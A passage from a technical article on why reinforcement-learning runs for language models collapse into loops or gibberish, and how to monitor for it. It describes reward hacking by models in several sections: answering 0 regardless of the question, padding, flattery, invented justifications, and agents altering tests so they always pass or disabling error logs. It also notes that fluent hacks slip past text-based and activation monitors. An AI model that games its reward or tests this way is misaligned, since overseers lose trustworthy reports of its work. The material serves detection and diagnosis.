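The same exploit can leave the text intact. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model that learned to answer 0 to science questions regardless of the question. In its reasoning, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and on another question it found the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed. It gave 0 as the final answer to both and received the full reward each time. Unlike the model in Anthropic's triangle example, it didn't remark on the mismatch or try to correct it.

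These two cases show that a reward can lead to broken text even when it doesn't score broken text higher. The step scores in Zhang and colleagues' experiment rewarded repetition, whereas a reward for agreement depends only on the final answer. Whether the text before that answer degrades depends on other things, such as the strength of the KL penalty and the length of the run. A check for broken text would have caught the model that wrote random tokens but missed the one that reasoned well and answered 0, although both had found the same exploit.

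Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse by using the original model's majority answers as fixed labels. Answering everything with 0 doesn't match those labels, so it no longer earns the reward. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), ordinary majority voting led to sharp declines in three Qwen models, while a method that also used rephrased questions remained stable. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), refinements of majority voting reduce the risk, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

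### A small rise in repetition

The collapses so far are easy to see, but the effect can also be so small that it looks like ordinary variation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, with a language model scoring each story against a fixed rubric, a checklist of criteria such as a coherent plot. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

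| Model | Repetition score | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 11.51 | – |
| Fixed rubric | 13.58 | 57.5% |
| Growing rubric with paired comparisons | 7.52 | 73.9% |

The fixed rubric raised the repetition score by 18%, and a few stories contained stray foreign or meaningless tokens. One opening said a journalist had covered small-town oddities, but the words after "for" were replaced by a string of symbols. Still, a judge preferred these stories to the original model's more often than not. More repetition therefore didn't mean worse stories overall, and stopping the run at the first increase in repetition might have lost an improvement.

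The last row shows Motwani and colleagues' own method. It compares stories in pairs and adds a new criterion to the rubric every 100 steps, so the model has less time to exploit any one criterion. Repetition fell by 35% from the original level. Because the method changes both the comparison and the rubric, we can't tell from the repetition scores which change helped.

They chose 100 steps after training models on one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving on that criterion for all 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. This is small-scale overoptimization, and it can happen without any broken text, as when a story's plot gets tighter while its dialogue gets worse.

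### Hacks in good prose

Wang and colleagues observe that in large models, reward hacking "rarely looks like total task collapse". More often the model learns to look good to whatever scores it. Their survey sorts the exploits by what the model takes advantage of, and most of their examples are fluent.

Padding is the most common form of reward hacking, because reward models learn people's preference for longer answers. Wang and colleagues cite work in which answers grew longer with each round of training, and in which length accounted for a large part of the apparent gains from RLHF. Process reward models have the same bias, and give a longer step a higher score even if its logic is unchanged. A padded answer restates its points in new words, so it would fall far below Pipis and colleagues' threshold for a loop.

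Flattery exploits people's preference for answers that agree with them. The survey describes a test of twelve models in which the larger ones flattered users more, perhaps because they were better at inferring what a user believed. If greater ability makes flattery easier, this kind of reward hacking could grow even as loops become rarer.

A model can also invent its reasoning. If a checker scores only the final answer, a correct guess with a made-up justification gets the same score as a valid proof. The justification has to look like real reasoning only if the reasoning is scored too, and then fluent prose is part of the exploit.

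One exploit in the survey falls between fluent and broken text. Some reasoning models, when rewarded for accuracy and consistency, produced repetitive thoughts and pointless self-correction that looked like careful work. A measure of repeated ideas might detect this, but it would also flag a model that was stuck on a hard problem rather than exploiting the reward.

Broken text is much less likely to pass when the grader runs the code. Even a model that hard-codes the expected outputs has to write valid code, because a syntax error fails the test. An agent with access to the test files can go further and change the tests so that they always pass, or turn off the error log. These edits must also work, so the reward favors working code even when the model cheats.

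Only the code has to be valid, though. A reward based entirely on tests gives the model no reason to write broken text, but its reasoning and comments can degrade without affecting the score, as the reasoning did in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment.

### Which rewards make broken text likely

The sensitivity of an alarm that uses broken text to detect reward hacking depends on whether the broken text earns a high score, earns the same score as good text, or loses the reward. The table applies these three cases to the kinds of reward discussed here.

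| Reward | Effect of broken text on the score | Symptom to expect | Cheapest useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores, added up | Can raise it | Long repetition loops | Repetition rate |
| Language-model judge | Can raise it if the judge is easy to fool | Answers of a few words | Average length |
| Fixed rubric | Small or none | Slightly more repetition, stray tokens | Comparison with the starting model |
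| Agreement among the model's own answers | None before the final answer | Random tokens, or no symptom | Share of problems that get the same final answer |
| Executed tests | Broken code loses the reward | Usually none in the code | A reader who checks the code |

An alarm that counts only repetition would catch the failure in the first row but miss most of the others. Adding answer length would catch many judge failures. The measure for self-agreement doesn't depend on the text being broken, so it would also catch the model that answered 0 to everything.

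For executed tests, sensitivity is probably close to zero, and healthy text is no evidence that the model is solving its tasks honestly. The published collapses may also overstate sensitivity in the other rows. Developers are likely to notice a run that ends in "Let9" but may never notice a model that pads its answers, so broken text is probably overrepresented among known cases of reward hacking.

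Improving the reward can also make broken text a less sensitive sign of reward hacking. A judge that rejects bare openings, or a penalty on repeated phrases, removes the crudest exploits but leaves the fluent ones. If loops disappear after such a change, the model may have stopped hacking, or it may have switched to padding. Loop counts can't distinguish these cases, but comparing the reward with an independent measure of quality would.

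When loops appear, their scores help show whether the reward is responsible. Developers can take several answers to the same problem and compare the scores of those that loop with the scores of those that don't. If the looping answers score higher, training reinforces the loops. If they score lower, training discourages them and the cause is probably elsewhere. Equal scores would fit a reward that doesn't depend on the text, as in training on agreement.

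### Looking inside the model

Because fluent hacks leave few traces in the text, some researchers look for them in the model's internal activity instead. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking, and fine-tuned control versions on ordinary instructions. They recorded the models' activations at each token and used a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to break each activation down into a few simpler features. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two versions apart, and averaged its estimates over all tokens and several layers to get one score per answer.

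They tested this monitor on models trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples, none of which the classifier had seen. They used GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers as the correct labels. The monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.76 and 0.95 on the mixtures. The lowest score came from a Llama model trained with only 5% hacking examples, so the monitor was least reliable in one of the cases where a warning would be most useful.

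The signal often appeared before the answer was finished. In the Llama model it was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in the Qwen model it grew towards the end. A monitor that reads only the first few hundred tokens would therefore work better for Llama than for Qwen.

The classifier learned to recognise which training data a model had seen, and those datasets may differ in style as well as in hacking. The models also learned to hack by imitating examples rather than by discovering exploits during reinforcement learning. Running the monitor on the model that answered 0 to every question would be a harder test, because that model's reasoning looked sound and its reward was perfect.

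## When a reinforcement learning run collapses, is the reward to blame?

A reinforcement learning run can end in loops or gibberish even if its reward is correct. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports runs on mathematics problems in which a checker gave +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were hitting the length limit. Training lasted about 5,000 GPU-hours with a looser limit on how fast tokens could gain probability, about 6,000 with higher numerical precision in the output layer, and about 7,000 with a different loss function. The reward was the same in all these runs, so it can't explain why some lasted longer than others.

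These failures arise in the step that turns rewards into changes in token probabilities. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Training then uses two quantities:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The advantage $A_i$ compares an answer's reward with those of the rest of its group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it in an answer with a negative one. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The ratio $\rho_t$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability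 when the model wrote the answer. Once the ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, clipping stops training from pushing the token's probability further in that direction.

### Entropy collapse and explosion

*DAPO* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO and an automatic answer checker. Entropy fell quickly, and the answers in some groups became almost identical. The paper attributes this to the clipping band. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the model writes new answers, so it needs at least 13 rounds of sampling to reach 10%. A token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Raising the limit to 1.28 cuts the rare token's minimum to 10 rounds, and it kept entropy higher in the paper's runs.

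Low entropy makes loops more likely, as a low temperature does, but it can also produce very short answers. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix software bugs, rewarding it only when the tests passed. Within about 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and the outputs shrank to about four tokens. The next run used the same reward and did not collapse, after Verma added a KL penalty and a method called Clip-Cov, which excludes from the update the tokens that are concentrating probability fastest.

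The reward in those runs was accurate but sparse. After several more changes, the sixth version stayed stable for 146 steps. Fixing the optimizer had removed the broken text, but the model still didn't learn, because it could hardly ever solve the tasks and so rarely earned a reward.

Entropy can also rise until the text turns into noise. In an earlier project to train a model that answers questions by searching, Verma tried to prevent collapse by adding a bonus for uncertainty. A large bonus produced incoherent text, and training was never stable with a smaller one. The model could earn the bonus by writing noise, so Verma's attempt to fix the optimizer had introduced a faulty reward.

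Falling entropy is weak evidence of a problem unless the held-out score also stalls or the answers in each group become alike. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, entropy fell in every experiment. Runs with 768 and 2,048 answers per step had almost the same entropy throughout, but the larger batch gave much better results.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

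Reinforcement learning usually runs the model in two programs, a fast one to generate answers and another to compute updates. Given the same weights and text, both should assign the same probability to each token. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes training in which these probabilities differed and the reward stopped growing. The team traced the gap to rounding in the output layer. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from just over 0.9 to over 0.99, and the reward then rose.

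A mismatch does harm because it shifts the ratio $\rho_t$ just as a change to the model from training would. Before the first update, every ratio should be 1. When Verma rounded the sampler's weights to four bits to save memory, 18.6% of the ratios fell outside the band from 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping could then drop many tokens from the update because of the rounding alone. The rounded model was also about 5% slower in his test.

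The same comparison can reveal a sampler that is still using old weights. Verma lists a bug in a common training library that caused this after a pause, so the reward never changed. In that case the gap would start near zero and grow with each update. The check takes one batch of answers and doesn't involve the reward, so it makes sense to run it before looking for a fault in the reward.

### Mixture-of-experts models

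A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Verma estimates that roughly 10% of tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B go to a different subnetwork after one update. The ratio for such a token compares the outputs of different subnetworks, so it can be very large even if the model as a whole has barely changed. His first GRPO run on this model collapsed by step 10, with an average reward of about −0.95.

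GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s = \left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose that in an answer of 100 tokens, half have a ratio of 1.5 and half have a ratio of 0.67. All 100 ratios lie outside the usual band, but they cancel out, so $s$ is about 1.

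Because $s$ stays close to 1, it needs a much narrower band. Verma recommends about 0.0003 to 0.0004 on either side, and warns that the usual 0.2 can crash a run on its first step. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a band of about that width worked poorly, and one about ten times wider worked better.

The evidence for GSPO is mixed. A later 50-step run by Verma with ordinary GRPO on the same model remained stable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, several GSPO runs suddenly got worse midway through training, and the team found no bug. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for an 8-billion-parameter model, but not for the larger Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model.

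### How the loss averages long answers

The way the loss averages over tokens affects how strongly training discourages loops, for example when a batch contains a correct answer of 500 tokens and a wrong one that loops for 10,000.

| Averaging method | Weight of a token in the sound answer | Weight of a token in the loop | Loop's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each answer, then across answers | 1/1,000 | 1/20,000 | 50% |
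| Over all tokens at once | 1/10,500 | 1/10,500 | 95% |

The original GRPO averages the loss within each answer, so if a looping answer is twenty times as long as a sound one, each of its tokens gets a twentieth of the weight. Training therefore discourages each repeated token less as the loop gets longer. *DAPO* reports that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that entropy and length grew unhealthily under this averaging. After a switch to averaging over all tokens, the test score rose by only one point, but training became more stable.

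Averaging over all tokens can let one long loop dominate an update. The MiniMax team averaged this way and found that long, repetitive answers produced gradients large enough to threaten the run.

Verma gives the opposite advice to *DAPO*, arguing that averaging over all tokens encourages long answers. Part of his explanation is that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty over many tokens, but that is an effect of averaging within each answer. He also changed the reward in the same run as the averaging, so we can't tell from his results which change helped. The arithmetic supports averaging over all tokens when outputs loop.

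A setting that seems unrelated to the reward can also make answers collapse. The *DAPO* recipe drops groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, and samples new problems to replace them. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) tested this filter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with school arithmetic problems and a reward that included a term besides correctness. Two runs used the same reward and differed only in the metric the filter used.

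| Filter based on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 40 steps | Mean length before | Mean length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 71.6% | 16.0% | 266 tokens | 14 tokens |
| Correctness | 71.4% | 76.3% | 271 tokens | 310 tokens |

When the filter used the total score, groups of wrong answers passed because the extra term gave them slightly different scores. Suppose four wrong answers score 0, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.03. GRPO divides by their tiny spread, so the best of them gets an advantage of 1.3, while a correct answer in a group that is half correct gets only 1.0. The model therefore learned strongly from differences unrelated to solving the problem. The extra term supplied the wrong incentive, but it was harmless when the filter used correctness instead.

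### When a cut-off counts as a wrong answer

An answer cut off at the length limit usually has no final result, so the checker marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. Two nearly identical solutions can then get opposite rewards because one finished just before the limit and the other would have finished just after it. These rewards are contradictory targets in the sense used here, although the label and the checker are both correct. *DAPO* suggests that such penalties confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid.

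The ByteDance team first tried overlong filtering, which leaves cut-off answers out of the update. It later added a soft penalty that, with a limit of 20,480 tokens, starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at the limit. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. The table shows the score on the 2024 AIME as the team added each technique.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
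|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + soft penalty for length | 41 |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42 |
| + dropping all-right and all-wrong groups | 50 |

The two changes to overlong answers account for 9 of the 20 points gained. The exact split depends on the order in which the team added the techniques. The contest also has only 30 problems, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence.

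Later results show that filtering can also do harm. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), filtering helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000, and was worse than no filtering at 32,000. In *VL Norm* (2025), neither filtering nor the soft penalty helped a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle, and filtering produced the longest answers.

These findings are consistent with each other if the length limit determines what kind of answer gets cut off. A short limit cuts off many sound solutions, so penalising cut-off answers gives the model a wrong training signal. When the limit is generous, more of the cut-off answers are probably loops or attempts that were going to fail anyway. Those should be penalised, and filtering them out removes the penalty.

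*EasyPPO* (2026) shows that filtering can fail badly in PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. When the team excluded cut-off answers from training both networks, almost every answer eventually ran to the length limit. The reward on finished answers rose, but the overall reward stayed low. Training without any filter also collapsed repeatedly.

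Suppose a short method always finishes and is right 60% of the time. A long method finishes in only 10% of attempts, and 90% of those are right, so it succeeds in 9% of attempts overall. Training that ignores unfinished answers still favors the long method, because its finished answers are right more often. *EasyPPO* proposes filtering unfinished answers out of the language model's updates while letting the critic learn from all the answers.

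### Cut-offs and instability

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that the share of answers cut off before they finished often rose before a run broke down. With 768 answers per step, rates of 10% to 15% typically led to a decline from which the run didn't recover without intervention. In stable runs of the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. For Scout, it stayed below 1% for most of the run.

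A run with 2,048 answers per step remained stable even when the cut-off rate approached 7%. The team attributes this to having enough finished answers left to learn from. But with 768 answers and a 10% cut-off rate, 691 finished answers would still remain, so lost data alone seems too small to explain a collapse. The team didn't vary the cut-off rate by itself, so a rising rate may be a symptom of instability as well as a cause.

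To control length, the team interrupted long reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens with a phrase telling the model to give its final answer. Replacing these interruptions with a length penalty like the one in *DAPO* didn't improve the results.

The MiniMax team stopped loops while the model was writing. Searching for repeated strings missed too many variations, so the team used the high probability of tokens inside a loop instead, stopping any answer in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99. Ordinary text would almost never trigger this rule. Even if each token independently had a 99% chance of passing the threshold, the chance of 3,000 passing in a row would be below one in a trillion. But the rule would miss gibberish and many loops that repeat an idea in different words, because it needs a long stretch of near-certain tokens.

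*MiniMax-M1* also reports that as the team raised the length limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in stages, the ends of long answers became garbled late in each stage. Wrong answers had lengthened faster than right ones and often reached the limit. Training would then have mostly lowered the probability of the text at the ends of long answers. Like lowering the probability of rejected answers in DPO, this doesn't specify what the model should write instead. A reward can therefore contribute to garbled text even when it correctly marks these answers wrong.

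*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checks the ends of cut-off answers for repeated four-token sequences and text copied from the prompt, to distinguish loops from answers that needed more tokens. A developer can run the same check during training, then retry some of the cut-off problems with twice the token limit to see how many finish correctly.

### Signatures in practice

Verma's catalogue lists 21 failures and the measurements that revealed them. It rests mainly on one author's small-budget runs, often with a single random seed. Some of his early scores fell sharply on larger tests, in one case from 67% to 56%. The patterns are therefore more useful than the exact step numbers.

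| Failure | What the measurements show | Typical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, answers become identical, KL divergence spikes | 20–50 |
| All answers in a group get the same reward | Differences in reward vanish and updates shrink towards zero | 30–80 |
| Late collapse | A healthy run fails suddenly after entropy has fallen under a constant learning rate | 80–200 |
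| Unstable ratios in a mixture-of-experts model | A few ratios become huge and clipping affects almost every token | Before 50 |
| Reward hacking through repetition | Reward holds or rises while an independent judge's score falls | 50–150 |
| Different chat templates in training and testing | Reward rises, test score falls, format errors appear only in the test | From step 1 |

In the last row, the test score fell while the reward rose, even though the reward was sound. This pattern is the classic sign of reward hacking, but it can have other causes, so researchers should check the test answers for format errors before changing the reward.

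KL divergence is also hard to interpret on its own. It jumped in the runs where models exploited a judge or a reward for agreement, but Verma also saw it spike during entropy collapse. The *DAPO* recipe has no KL penalty, because reasoning models can move far from their starting point while they improve.

The best way to separate the causes is to restart from a checkpoint saved before the collapse and change one thing at a time. If a different clipping band or higher precision prevents the failure while the reward stays the same, the optimizer was at least partly responsible. If the model produces the same high-scoring broken text under several optimizer settings, the reward is the more likely cause. The final table shows the pattern expected when only one of the three faults is present.

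| Measurement | Faulty reward | Unstable optimizer | Tight length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Rises or stays high | Stalls or falls, often suddenly | Stays low overall, but is higher among finished answers |
| Held-out score | Falls or stalls while the reward rises | Usually falls with the reward | Improves when the test allows longer answers |
| KL divergence | Often rises, sometimes with a jump | Often spikes near the collapse | No typical pattern |
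| Entropy | No typical pattern | Falls close to zero or rises sharply | No typical pattern |
| Sampler–trainer gap | Small | Large if precision, old weights or routing is the cause, otherwise small | Small |
| Cut-off rate | High if the reward favours length, low if it favours short answers | Often rises as answers start to loop | High, with little repetition at the ends of answers |

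## How well could these symptoms work as a training alarm?

Entropy, KL divergence and the other measurements that separate a faulty reward from an unstable optimizer are most useful once someone knows that a run has failed. An alarm has to come earlier, and degenerate outputs could provide one. While a model is writing an answer, a monitor could predict a loop early enough for the software to stop or restart the answer. Over a whole training run, developers could count broken answers to detect that the model is getting worse. Researchers have tested loop prediction more carefully than these counts, and their results show the limits of simple text measures.

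### Predicting a loop within one answer

De Negri and colleagues designed an evaluation called PREWARN to distinguish monitors that predict a failure from those that only recognise it. They applied it to loops in three chat models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model wrote 10 answers to each of 3,630 prompts about mathematics, code, medicine and other subjects, and the researchers marked the token where the first loop began in each degenerate answer. They set every monitor's threshold on separate data so that at most 5% of healthy answers would raise an alarm. They then checked whether the first alarm came before or after the loop began.

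The rule based only on length never gave a warning before an answer ended. It flags an answer only when it reaches the token limit, typically 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop has begun. It did sort finished answers well, with an AUROC (the chance that a random degenerate answer scores higher than a random healthy one) above 0.998 for every model.

The team's own monitors were linear probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations at one layer, trained to fire from 256 tokens before a loop onwards. An adapted probe also has trainable parameters in the layers below it, so the software has to run those layers a second time. The table shows how often each monitor's first alarm came before the loop, among the degenerate answers it flagged.

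| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms at random | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Length only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated n-grams in a long window | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Low average entropy | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Linear probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe | 72% | 58% | 39% |

The probes raised alarms before most loops in Apertus and Llama. The plain probe's median alarm came 172 tokens before the loop in Apertus and 137 before it in Llama, but 108 tokens after the loop had started in Mistral. None of the untrained measures did much better than random alarms. A repetition count can't detect a loop before its first cycle is complete, because no text has repeated yet.

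Even the successful probes would be awkward to use. On Apertus, the plain probe flagged every degenerate answer and 5.6% of the healthy ones. Only 3.2% of answers were degenerate, so stopping every flagged answer would interrupt about 17 healthy answers for every 10 degenerate ones. On prompts from two sources left out of the probes' training, the share of flagged loops that the plain probe caught early fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. Loops in Apertus and Llama also tended to begin after a healthy answer would have ended, so the probes may partly be measuring length.

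AUROC did not reflect these differences. When the team kept only the highest-scoring token in each Apertus answer and erased the other scores, AUROC stayed the same, but the share of early alarms fell to 1% or 2%. De Negri and colleagues compare this with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on those made before doctors had ordered the first tests or treatment. A training alarm could likewise have a high AUROC even if it fires only once the collapse is obvious.

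Duan and colleagues tried to predict statement loops in reasoning models. Their monitor averages the model's last-layer activations over each sentence and converts the result into a score $x_i$, which is high if the sentence resembles those found in loops. It then keeps a running total:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $r$ is the average score in text that doesn't loop. A single odd sentence has little effect, but a series of them raises $S$, and the alarm sounds once $S$ has stayed above a limit for several sentences. Across eight models, the monitor gave an early alarm for 64% to 76% of loops, an average of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the text began to repeat. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of healthy answers. The longer lead may partly reflect a different definition of where a loop starts, because PREWARN uses the first token of the first cycle, before any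 text has repeated.

The test set was balanced between looping and healthy answers, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the early detection rate was 74% and the false alarm rate was 24%, so about three quarters of the alarms on a balanced set are correct. But the same model fell into statement loops on only 7% of the 2025 AIME problems, where the same rates would make only 18% of the alarms correct.

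### Noticing that a run is going wrong

A developer can tell that a training run is going wrong by counting the broken answers among a few thousand finished ones, without predicting loops before they happen. It therefore doesn't matter that the length rule fires late within each answer. The count only has to rise before the run has wasted much computing time.

*Demystifying OPD* shows that simple counts can work as a training alarm. It tracked the cut-off rate and the repetition rate while three student models learned from teachers' feedback on their own answers. At first, accuracy improved and the repetition rate stayed near zero. Then, within about 30 training steps, almost every training answer began to hit the length limit and the repetition rate rose to between 30% and 60%. On a separate set of mathematics problems, both rates jumped at nearly the same step as accuracy fell, so the counts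 detected the collapse but didn't forecast it. A developer who checked every 10 steps could have stopped the run during the change, but checks every 100 steps might have revealed it only after it was over.

The same runs show why a single threshold for every run would fail. While training was still going well, about 50% of the smallest student's training answers and 23% of the larger students' reached the limit. An alarm set at 10%, a level that often preceded failure in other reinforcement learning runs, would have gone off from the start.

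The alarm would have detected the collapse, but it would have been wrong to blame contradictory targets, because the teacher and the loss stayed the same throughout. The paper traces the collapse to repeated tokens, which received a larger advantage than other tokens (about four to nine times as large after the collapse). Once repetition became common, each update made it more common.

Training statistics may give earlier warning than the text does. Verma reports that in most of his failed runs, signs of trouble appeared in entropy, the spread of rewards within a group, KL divergence, gradient size or the rate of format errors 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly broke. He recommends setting limits before the run starts, such as intervening if entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) uses a narrower sign: tokens in below-average answers whose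 probability has fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of what it was when the model wrote them. These signals are useful for confirming an alarm based on text because they don't require anyone to read the answers.

### How far to trust an alarm

The value of an alarm depends on how common faults are. Published work mostly describes individual collapses rather than failure rates across many similar runs, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a company does 2,000 fine-tuning runs and 5% of them have a certain fault. An alarm with 60% sensitivity flags 60 of the 100 faulty runs. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also flags 190 of the 1,900 healthy ones. Of the 250 alarms, 60, or 24%, come from faulty runs.

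| Rule for raising the alarm | Faulty runs flagged | Healthy runs flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check fires | 60 | 190 | 24% |
| Either of two independent checks fires | 84 | 361 | 19% |
| Both of two independent checks fire | 36 | 19 | 65% |
| Both of two overlapping checks fire | 36 | 95 | 27% |
| One check fires, with 10% sensitivity | 10 | 190 | 5% |

Requiring a second, equally strong and independent check to fire as well raises the predictive value from 24% to about 65%, but the combined alarm misses 64 faulty runs instead of 40. The gain depends on the checks being independent. In the fourth row, the second check also fires in half of the healthy runs that the first one flagged, and it adds almost nothing. Two measures of repetition would overlap like this because one harmless cause, such as a batch of harder prompts, can raise both. A repetition count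 and a drop in held-out accuracy would overlap less.

In the last row, sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, so an alarm leaves the chance of a fault unchanged at 5%. This may be roughly true of SFT on contradictory facts, where the best-fitting model gives one answer or the other in normal sentences. With one check at 60% sensitivity, the absence of an alarm only lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to 2.3%, because 40 of the 1,750 unflagged runs are faulty.

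A team would have to estimate these rates from few runs. If an alarm fires in 2 of 20 healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. To estimate sensitivity, the team could create faulty runs by reversing some labels or adding contradictory examples. These deliberate faults may be cruder than real ones, so the estimate would probably be too high.

### How many answers to check

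If a symptom occurs in a share $p$ of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent answers is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a symptom at least once, a developer needs about $3/p$ samples, where $p$ is the fraction of answers that show it. A symptom in 1% of answers takes about 300 samples. Anthropic estimates that answer thrashing in Mythos Preview occurs in 0.01% of answers, which would take about 30,000. A single sighting is also weak evidence about the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.02%, a developer would need about 235,000 answers from each model.

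A small test set therefore can't be used to monitor the rarest symptoms, but reinforcement learning produces large numbers of transcripts anyway. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand from Mythos Preview's training and had another Claude model summarise them and rate how surprising or concerning each one was. Researchers then read some of the summaries and transcripts. A sample of 300,000 would contain about 30 cases of thrashing. The review also found a few cases where the output looped after the task was finished or switched languages unexpectedly.

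### A cheap monitor

For more common symptoms, a few thousand answers per checkpoint are enough. A developer could choose 500 held-out prompts that cover the model's intended tasks and include some on which the starting model already loops. At each checkpoint, the model would write four sampled answers and one greedy answer to each prompt. That makes 2,500 answers, about as many as three training steps produce in a run with 768 answers per step.

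The prompts have to stay the same because loop rates vary between tasks. In the PREWARN data, 7.8% of Llama's answers looped on test prompts from the five main sources, but only 1.1% did on prompts from the two held-out sources. If the share of prompts from the main sources rose from 10% to 50%, the overall rate would rise from 1.8% to 4.5% even if the model didn't change. The decoding settings and length limit also have to stay fixed, with any repetition penalty turned off so it doesn't hide loops.

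The starting model provides the baseline. If 40 of its 2,000 sampled answers (2%) loop, repeat samples would usually contain between about 28 and 52 loops by chance. A later checkpoint with 80 would stand out. Testing the starting model twice with different random draws would show whether the real variation is this small.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a healthy run has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold at each of 50 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%. Requiring two crossings in a row cuts that chance to about 0.5%, if the crossings are independent. Duan and colleagues found a similar benefit within single answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, requiring a sustained signal lowered false alarms from 44% to 24%, while early detection fell only from 82% to 74%.

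The monitor should record at least the cut-off rate, the repetition rate, the average length and the share of prompts that get the same final answer. The last two can reveal models that have learned to write only a few words or to answer 0 to every prompt. Repetition is easiest to detect by checking only the end of an answer, so that a long normal opening doesn't dilute it. *Demystifying OPD* compresses the last 10,000 characters and counts an answer as repetitive if those characters shrink more than tenfold. Shorter answers need a shorter window. The end token's probability after a fixed set of finished answers is also worth recording because it can be measured without generating text.

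These results should be broken down by prompt. A loop rate of 5% could mean that every prompt causes a loop one time in 20, or that 25 of the 500 prompts cause one every time. In the first case, the chance of a given prompt looping in four out of four samples is about six in a million, so even one prompt that did this would point to a problem with that kind of task. A small rise across all prompts would suggest a general change in the model.

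### What to check after an alarm

The best order starts with checks that take minutes and leaves those that need new training until last.

1. Read about 20 of the flagged answers. When De Negri and colleagues had people review the language model's labels, most of the mistakes were lists or exhaustive searches that were still making progress.
2. Run the same weights and prompts on a second serving program, without quantization or runtime safeguards. If the symptom disappears, the model itself is probably sound.
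3. Inspect the tokens of a training example, including its chat template, end token and loss mask. Verma describes models that begin to recite search results or tool outputs because the loss included those tokens. He also recommends storing a fingerprint of the rendered template with each run, so that a mismatch between training and testing is easy to spot.
4. Find the checkpoint where the symptom first rose above the baseline, and list what changed around that step, such as the data, reward, learning rate or length limit.
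5. Look at the results for each prompt. If the broken answers come from a few tasks, check their labels, wording and tools. If they come from everywhere, compare entropy, the sampler–trainer gap and the other run statistics with the patterns expected from each fault.
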